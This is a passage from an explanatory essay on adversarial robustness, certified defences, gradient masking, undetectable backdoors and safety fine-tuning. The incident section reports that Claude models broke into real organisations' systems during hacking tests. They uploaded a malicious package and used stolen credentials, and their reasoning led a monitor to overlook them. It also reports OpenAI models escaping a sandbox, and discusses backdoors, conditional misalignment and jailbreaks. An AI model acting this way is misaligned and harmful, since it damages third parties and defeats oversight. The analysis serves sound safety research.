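Adversarial training can also help with transfer learning, in which developers take a network trained on one task and retrain part or all of it on a new one. Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were more accurate on new tasks than ordinary networks, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. This suggests that adversarial training produces useful features, but developers still have to retrain the network on examples of the new task, so the result does not extend any guarantee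 to that task.

### Cues that stop working

A spurious feature is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may use the grass to identify cows and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious features. Many researchers had thought that relying on these features was what made models open to attack.

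They proved it for a simple system that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with bell-curve data. If θ is the list of weights and ε is the size of the change an adversary may make, the loss under attack is

E[ ( |y − prediction| + ε × ‖θ‖ )² ]

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, which the threat model tells us how to measure. The adversary adds ε × ‖θ‖ to every error, so training prefers small weights.

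Suppose feature A carries the quantity that the system has to predict, and feature B usually matches A in the training data. A system that uses only A gives it a weight of 1, while one that uses both can give each a weight of ½ and make nearly the same predictions. An adversary whose total change (the square root of the sum of squares) is limited to ε can shift the first system's prediction by ε, but the second's by only about 0.71ε, because it has to split the change between two features. Training against this adversary therefore favours using B as well as A. If B later stops matching A, the system loses half its signal.

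The effect depends on how the threat model limits the adversary. If A and B have the same scale, an adversary that can change every feature by up to ε can shift a prediction based on either one by ε, so using B brings no advantage. If B is three times as large as A, a weight of ⅓ on B gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on A, and the adversary can shift that prediction by only ε/3.

The proof assumes that real and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is rarely true of photographs, so Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained networks. In one test, when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from a random category instead of their own, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and a strongly adversarially trained one lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the total change to the image suffered more from random backgrounds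 than ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. In another test, which put land birds and water birds on the wrong backgrounds, the counts were ten and six. The evidence that adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to backgrounds is therefore strong for a limit on the total change, but weak for the per-pixel limit that most image research uses.

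The networks also did worse on ObjectNet than their ordinary accuracy would predict. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, often from odd angles. The networks did not show this extra loss on Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions, taken as a whole. Noise and blur degrade an object and its background equally, but they leave the object in its usual setting, such as a cow on grass.

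In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that five categories were usually slightly red and the other five slightly green. Models trained on these photographs were more accurate under attack when the tint was more reliable, as long as the test photographs were tinted the same way. A model's accuracy under attack can therefore depend partly on a cue that will be missing when the model is used.

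More recent tests have not contradicted this. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that spurious cues are significantly harder for models than other kinds of shift, even when several of the others occur together. It also finds that large pre-trained models, which do well on artificial datasets, often help less on real ones. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors against three families of attack on two video datasets. Training on a variety of attacks made the detectors more resistant, but the benefit was limited when the videos came from a different dataset. In some cases where test conditions differed most from training, adversarial training appeared to make the detectors more vulnerable.

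Developers can also include natural variation in the threat model from the start. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first trains a model to generate a natural change, such as snow, at different strengths. A classifier then trains on the versions of each picture that this model produces, instead of on versions with small pixel changes. In one experiment, classifiers trained this way on street signs with no snow or light snow did better than the comparison classifiers in heavier snow. The method depends on developers identifying the type of change in advance.

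### When the right answer changes

A certificate that a classifier's answer will not change within some distance of an input is useful only if the right answer does not change within that distance either.

A hypothetical monitor for a vaccine refrigerator should report "safe" up to 8.0 °C and "spoiled" above it. Its developers prove that it reports "safe" at 7.8 °C and at every reading within 0.5 °C of that. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the monitor will wrongly report "safe" at 8.2 °C, when the vaccine is spoiled. A perfect monitor would have a certified radius of only 0.2 °C at 7.8 °C.

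The same reasoning applies to any classifier. If two inputs have different right answers and a certificate forces the classifier to give them the same answer, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. Ignoring a difference that matters in this way is called excessive invariance. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier instead reacts to a difference that doesn't matter.

When the set of allowed changes is too large, a lower robust risk can even mean more real errors. The formula for robust risk compares the answer for the altered input with y, the right answer for the original input. If an adversary moves a reading from 7.8 °C to 8.2 °C, a monitor that correctly reports "spoiled" is counted as wrong, because "spoiled" was not the right answer at 7.8 °C.

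Developers could avoid this by keeping the radius smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different right answer. For photographs they don't know that distance, and differences in pixel values are a poor guide to differences in meaning. For example, an image might show a white handwritten 8 on a black square of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.15 gives a total change of 0.15 × √784 = 4.2, and the 8 remains easy to read. If erasing 16 white pixels turns the 8 into a 3, the total change is √16 = 4. A certificate with a radius of 4.2 covers the harmless noise, but it also requires the classifier to give the 8 and the 3 the same label.

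A classifier can ignore what matters in a picture. In an extreme case published in 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each picture of a digit, and the pixel's position gave away the right label, according to Yin and colleagues. The trained classifiers did badly once the pixel was removed. A classifier that depends on such a pixel could still answer "3" after someone replaced the 3 with an 8 but left the pixel in place.

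Excessive invariance is less of a concern at the radii commonly used for colour photographs, where the allowed changes rarely turn a cat into a dog. It becomes more serious as developers try to certify larger changes. Standard attacks look for inputs that change the model's answer, so they miss cases where the answer should have changed but didn't. To find those cases, testers would have to show people the altered pictures and ask what they depict.

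### A correct proof of too little

Ordinary software has the same problem, even though its behaviour is much easier to describe than a neural network's. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the central program that controls which other programs may use which parts of a computer. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024). In 2013 its developers proved that it protected confidentiality and integrity under a stated policy, so that programs could not read or change data they had no right to.

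A few years later, researchers discovered an attack called Spectre that violated the confidentiality guarantee. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work slightly changes how long later operations take. If the work depended on a secret, an attacker can measure these times and infer the secret without reading it directly.

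The seL4 proof was correct, but it described what programs could read and write and left out how long operations took. Since Spectre, researchers have known that seL4 also needs a constant-time property, meaning that its running time must not depend on secrets. Böhme calls such requirements unknown unknowns, because people recognise them only after someone has exploited their absence.

Even a known property must be defined precisely enough to check. A rule against guessing ahead at instructions that depend on a secret would deal with Spectre. Meltdown, a related attack, needs a separate rule about how often the processor finds data in its fast memory. Future processors may have other shortcuts that leak secrets through timing, and Böhme argues that seL4 would need a formal definition for each one to recover its original guarantee.

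The missing requirement may be mundane. In 2018 Google released a tool for Android phones that let people crop pictures. In 2023 researchers found that it left data from the cropped-out part in the file. Anyone who had cropped a card number out of a picture before sharing it might have shared the number too. A proof that the cropped picture looked right on the screen would not have ruled out this leak.

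Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which are worth using even though some fish will always slip through. The proof of seL4 still rules out every failure it describes if its assumptions hold.

### Break-ins without an attacker

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of several organisations while the company was testing the models' hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

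Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

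Anthropic's first review found only six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and METR, an independent organisation that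 evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate as well.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two later models did so in 31% and 33%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that their surroundings were simulated. Still, a failure that is very rare overall can be common in particular conditions. Pre-release tests had never combined an impossible exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real.

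Nobody was trying to misuse the models, so the incidents help show whether a guarantee against hostile users would also cover accidents. The closest existing protection to such a guarantee is the set of filters that Anthropic uses on its public models to block help with cyberattacks. The filters offer no proof, but when the company ran them on records of the three incidents it had studied closely, it found that they would have blocked all three. They were triggered near the start of each record, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. This supports Carlini's argument that protection against deliberate misuse also catches accidents. But the filters were off during the incidents, as is normal in such tests, because they would have interrupted legitimate exercises too. A guarantee for the public product would similarly not have applied to the system under test.

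A guarantee compatible with the tests would have to let the model hack machines, but only with their owners' permission. A command that is harmless against a fictional server is a crime against a real one, so a rule about the wording of requests or commands cannot distinguish the two cases. A hostile user could also have told the model, falsely, that it was in a simulation. If developers could prove that no instructions, true or false, would lead a model to enter a system without permission, the proof would cover these incidents too. A proof that the model refuses malicious people would not cover them, because the testers were not malicious.

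Anthropic also tested a filter that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents working for well-meaning users. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had much the same effect on the monitor as an attack would have, although nobody had designed it to deceive.

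Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable but which had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake, and later experiments suggest that such exercises reduce biased reasoning.

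Anthropic believes that cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented the incidents. Isolation doesn't require anyone to define which actions are harmful or to know why a model might take them, but it does require a barrier with no holes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

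## Does the failure of every known attack show that a system has no flaw?

A system with no flaw gives the same test results as one whose flaw nobody has found yet. For image classifiers, researchers can put numbers on the difference. Measured security is the share of photographs a classifier gets right under the attacks testers have tried. Real security is the share it would get right under the best attack the threat model allows. The certified share is the share proven to stay right under every such attack. *LiST* (2026) notes that real security lies between the certified share and the measured one.

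Developers can raise measured security by making the classifier harder to fool, or by making it harder for the attack to find the inputs that fool it. The second method does not change real security.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers, like projected gradient descent, follow the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if a given pixel were slightly brighter. If the gradient is zero or wrong, the attack finds nothing, even when inputs that would fool the classifier are close by.

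The cat-and-dog classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. An attacker who could change each brightness value by 0.01 could shift the total by 100, which cut accuracy from 98% to 8%. Suppose the developers round every value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the photograph. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The search therefore never changes the photograph, and accuracy under this attack is about 98%.

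However, if the brightness values are evenly spread, about one pixel in ten is close enough to a rounding boundary for a change of 0.01 to push it across in the direction the attacker wants. Each of those 1,000 pixels then changes by 0.1 after rounding, which shifts the total by 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, as before. Real accuracy is still about 8%. The attacker can find the right changes by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

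A defence can make attacks fail by hiding the gradients they rely on, which researchers call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient, and an attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation. Others add randomness, so that the gradient is different each time, and an attacker can average over many random draws. Others run a network repeatedly in a loop, which can make the gradient vanish or explode, and an attacker can rewrite the problem to remove the loop.

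Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack when used alone, and the seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

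After that, researchers were expected to design attacks specifically against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more published defences, although the developers of each had tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

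### A defence that improved under attack

A defence's own results sometimes reveal gradient masking by contradicting what should happen under attack. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attacker who may change each pixel by half its full range can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier should then do better than guessing.

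Sabre, a defence published at a leading computer security conference in 2024, failed this last check. Its developers reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could make changes that large. They later replied that the objection was sound in theory, but that no particular attack was guaranteed to find the damaging changes. This is true, which is why a high score against a particular attack is weak evidence of real security.

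Sabre cleans up an image before passing it to a classifier. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke all four released versions, each by changing about one line of code. In the first version, the test code replaced a usable gradient with a poor approximation. With the true gradient, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The second version added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the damaging inputs. The third used rounding with a gradient of exactly zero and seemed to keep 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 0% again when Carlini left out the rounding while searching for damaging inputs.

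Sabre is also the defence that Carlini broke in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* by changing one character of the attack. The classifier correctly labelled about 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but nearly 100% of a sample under the developers' own attack. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient made the classifier more accurate, going the opposite way should make it less accurate. He flipped the sign of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 5%. In the written account, the same change reduced the fourth version's accuracy to 4%, which is worse than guessing among ten categories.

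The developers instead said that accuracy rose under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and so also removes noise that was already in the picture. That might explain a small improvement, but not why the classifier failed when the attack ran in reverse. Carlini sent the developers the altered images from the fourth attack, but they did not confirm the result.

Failed attacks can still be good evidence that a defence works. When Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with their new methods, it kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% its developers had measured. A result that holds up against skilled outsiders trying to break the defence deserves much more trust than one from the developers' own tests. Carlini says that two days are enough to tell whether a new defence for image classifiers works, but doubts that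 anyone can do the same for a language model.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A better search can expose gradient masking. Cryptographers have shown that for some flaws, no feasible search is good enough.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company dishonestly builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. It can then sell applicants a service that slightly alters their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank always approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate.

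A backdoor in this sense consists of a training procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key, and a second procedure that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

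The simpler of the two constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the secret key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the classifier, treating one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoor does not affect average accuracy.

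The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original classifier and the backdoored version disagree. The construction works for any classifier and can survive further training. But the proof covers only testers who send inputs and look at the answers. A tester who reads the code may notice a signature check, even if they can't trigger the backdoor.

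The other construction hides the backdoor even from people who can inspect the whole network. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The company trains the last layer exactly as the method prescribes, on the right data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any input then reverses the sign of every value in the first layer, which reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with all its parameters and training data, if certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

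Anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key used in this construction. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, not the deep networks that developers use for photographs.

Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example next to every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust one. Its robust risk could be close to 1 even though every feasible attack failed.

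The theorems show that someone can deliberately build such classifiers. This rules out the general claim that a system must be free of flaws if every efficient test has failed to find one. The theorems don't show that ordinary training produces such classifiers, so they don't settle how often testing would miss bad behaviour that training itself conceals.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

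Developers often protect a language model with a filter, a smaller program that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on such filters, assuming that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. This assumption is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and developers would have to make sure that it was trustworthy too.

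The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests. For each such source, there is a model and a second source of requests that lead this model to produce harmful output, and no filter of the weaker kind can tell the two sources apart. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some computations cannot be done faster than a certain minimum time. The general idea is that a model with more computing power than the filter can work out things that the filter cannot.

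According to a related theorem, when it is very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model does.

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models that no weaker filter can protect, and they acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. Their theorem doesn't show that the filter on a given chatbot has a hole that anyone could find in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as a fact about every system of this kind.

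Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, one that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine also reports that other researchers have since exploited the difference in power between filter and model in several commercial chatbots. Those attacks make the practical concern hard to dismiss, although the theorem alone doesn't establish it. The theorem also doesn't rule out protections that use the model's internal workings.

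### Proof by bound propagation

A certificate doesn't depend on searching for bad inputs, so it also rules out any backdoor triggered by a change within the allowed set.

By Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, no efficient method can distinguish the honest networks in their second construction from the networks with a backdoor. A certification method could never certify the backdoored networks, so if an efficient one certified the honest networks, it would distinguish the two. An efficient method must therefore fail to certify the honest networks too, at least against changes as large as the backdoor needs. In practice, developers get certificates mainly by training networks that are easy to certify.

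An invented network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, can illustrate how interval bound propagation works. An adversary may change each input by up to 0.1. The first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The second adds a and b, and the network outputs "cat" if the total is above 0.5.

- x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
- a therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and b between 0.0 and 0.4.
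- The total lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the answer is always "cat".

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 instead. The lower bound of 0.6 is then too low to prove that the answer is always "cat". The answer is still always "cat", because a + b equals 2x₁, which never falls below 0.8. The method misses this because it treats a and b as if they could reach their lowest values together, but a is lowest when x₂ is small and b when x₂ is large.

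A slower method can divide the problem into cases. If it splits the range of x₂ into four equal parts and bounds each part separately, the lower bound on the total rises to 0.75, which completes the proof. Methods of this kind, called complete verification methods, always reach an answer given enough time. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

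The way a network is trained greatly affects what these methods can prove. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes two networks for handwritten digits. One had ordinary adversarial training and kept 93.8% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The other had training designed to keep its interval bounds tight. It kept 94.3% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 93.8%. A verifier's failure to certify a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has a flaw.

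### Proof by smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which has a classifier vote on noisy copies of a photograph, works with any classifier, however large, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If at least a share p of noisy copies get the winning label, and p is more than half, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

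R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is the limit on the total change to the photograph, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 97.7% of noisy copies are labelled "cat". On the bell curve, 97.7% corresponds to 2 standard deviations, so R = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. With brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, a change of that size could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by about 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 each.

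According to the proof, the classifier most affected by the adversary's change has a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", at right angles to the direction of the change. For this classifier, a change of 1.0 moves all the noisy copies 2 standard deviations towards the boundary, which reduces the share of "cat" answers from 97.7% to 50%. Any smaller change leaves "cat" with a majority, and every other classifier does at least as well.

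Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it from a sample. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.93%. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.6. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also makes the photograph harder to recognise.

### Certificates by 2026

A third approach limits how fast a network's output can change. If the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, and the winning answer leads by a margin m, then no change smaller than m/K can overturn it. For a deep network, developers can calculate K by multiplying the limits of the separate layers, but the product soon becomes too large to be useful. In a network of 32 layers with a limit of 1.2 each, K could be as high as 1.2³², or about 340. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson,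 2026) keeps the limit at 1 in every layer, mostly by using operations that preserve distances. It certifies networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

The table gives results from Hu and colleagues and from Cohen and colleagues, and bound propagation results from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

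| Method | Photographs | Allowed change | Correct when unaltered (%) | Certified correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per colour value | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| Bound propagation, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| Bound propagation, 2026 | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per colour value | 39.8 | 30.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in total | 92.7 | 81.7 |
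| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in total | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 36/255 in total | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1 in total | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 in total | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1 in total | 57 | 37 |

Smoothing has improved since 2019. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) in front of an ordinary classifier. Without retraining either, they certified 71% of ImageNet photographs against any total change of up to 0.5. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise wrongly, which distorts the picture the classifier receives. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the most damaging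 of these distortions and set new records on ImageNet and two smaller collections.

Progress has been slower for larger changes to every pixel. Kaulen and colleagues found that at 8/255, the original 2019 form of interval bound propagation still does about as well as its successors. The best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 73.71% of photographs under attacks of the same size, more than twice the certified share in the table. No one knows how much of that 73.71% it would still classify correctly under a perfect attack.

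### What a certificate leaves unproved

The certified changes are small. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a total change of 1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255. A certificate of this size does not cover a backdoor that needs a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing as a remedy for backdoors, but they warn that a dishonest trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that survives smoothing. A certificate may also be correct but cover the wrong property.

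Certificates from smoothing can also be false. Hu and colleagues put the usual error rate below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 false certificates in a million. They consider this unacceptable where security is critical. Reducing the risk requires running the model on more noisy copies of each photograph. Smoothing already takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs per photograph, so most researchers have tested it on 1,000 photographs or fewer.

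Another reason published scores for certified training are somewhat too high is that researchers commonly adjust their training settings on the same photographs they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues adjusted the settings on separate photographs, the results were nearly always worse. The individual certificates remain valid, but new photographs will receive fewer of them.

Finally, the program that produces the proof can contain errors. Computers round numbers, for example, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of an annual competition between verification programs. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. The organisers usually don't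 know the right answer in advance, so when two programs give conflicting results, the one that reports a flaw must produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof therefore counts as correct if no program finds such an input.

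## Can training against failures hide them instead of removing them?

Gradient masking can hide a classifier's flaws from an attack without removing them, and training a model against bad behaviour may likewise hide the behaviour without removing it. When developers find that a model misbehaves, they usually collect examples, train the model to act differently and test it again. If it passes, the cause may be gone, or the model may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the examples.

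Chatbots that refuse harmful requests are a simple example of the problem. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe how a user can get around a refusal by putting the request in another language or in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Developers do most safety training after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and their examples cannot cover every input the model can handle, so fixing one gap may leave similar ones.

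### Two models that fit the same training

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot often gives reckless financial advice, and trains it on 5,000 ordinary chats that contain sound advice. The training could produce model A, which gives sound advice everywhere, or model B, which gives sound advice in chats but still often gives reckless advice when it fills in a spreadsheet. Both models answer correctly in all 5,000 training chats, so they have the same training loss. Testing them on another 1,000 chats won't reveal a difference either. But if 2% of real requests involve spreadsheets and model B answers half of those recklessly, it will give reckless advice in 10,000 of every million requests.

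Training can produce model B because gradient descent changes a model only as far as the change reduces the loss on the training examples. Once the chatbot handles the 5,000 chats correctly, the gradient is close to zero, and whatever produces the reckless advice in spreadsheets may stay as it was. A small addition that overrides the old behaviour in chats is enough to reduce the loss. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), call such an addition a "wrapper". They found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, and that a little more training can revive an ability that seemed to be gone.

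Training can also produce model A, which may be simpler because it doesn't have to distinguish chats from spreadsheets. The outcome depends partly on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

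Testers need more than further chats to tell whether training has removed a failure or only hidden it. They can add cues from the original bad examples, or set tasks very unlike the corrective training. They can also retrain the model briefly on the bad behaviour to see how quickly it returns, or examine the model's internal workings.

### What repeated correction leaves behind

Developers can repeatedly search for failures and retrain, but the search may get harder each time. If the first failure takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, developers will find 23 failures in a year and only 27 in ten years. The world is far more varied than any test, so users may well encounter the failures that remain.

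Looking inside the model could make the search easier, but alignment researchers have known since at least 2018 that if developers train away every failure their tools reveal, they may be left with exactly the failures that nobody can understand. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the tools can detect 80 of them. Removing those 80 makes the model safer but leaves 20 flaws, and the tools now give the same result as they would for a model with none. The outcome is worse if training hides some of the 80 from the tools instead of removing them. The advice in 2018 was to treat a single sign of a possible catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the project, instead of training the sign away and carrying on.

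The same reasoning suggests that researchers might find dangerous failures by studying a model on its training data, without having to guess what would trigger them. Gradient descent develops only abilities that help on that data. A model that competently pursues a bad goal has to use such abilities, so the parts that would cause the failure must already be active during training, though without doing harm. This argument doesn't cover simple blunders, which require no ability.

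### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced models like B by using common remedies for bad behaviour. Conditional misalignment is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains certain cues, so ordinary tests miss it. They began with emergent misalignment, which Betley and others had discovered in 2025 when a language model they fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

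Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompts in the bad examples so that the behaviour seems acceptable. The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Each model answered every question 100 times, and other language models judged the answers.

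For one test of mixing, the researchers generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They then trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and zero when the user was on a road trip instead. The model was also as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

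They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for this mixture and two other remedies.

| Remedy | Model | Without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
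| Mixing, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
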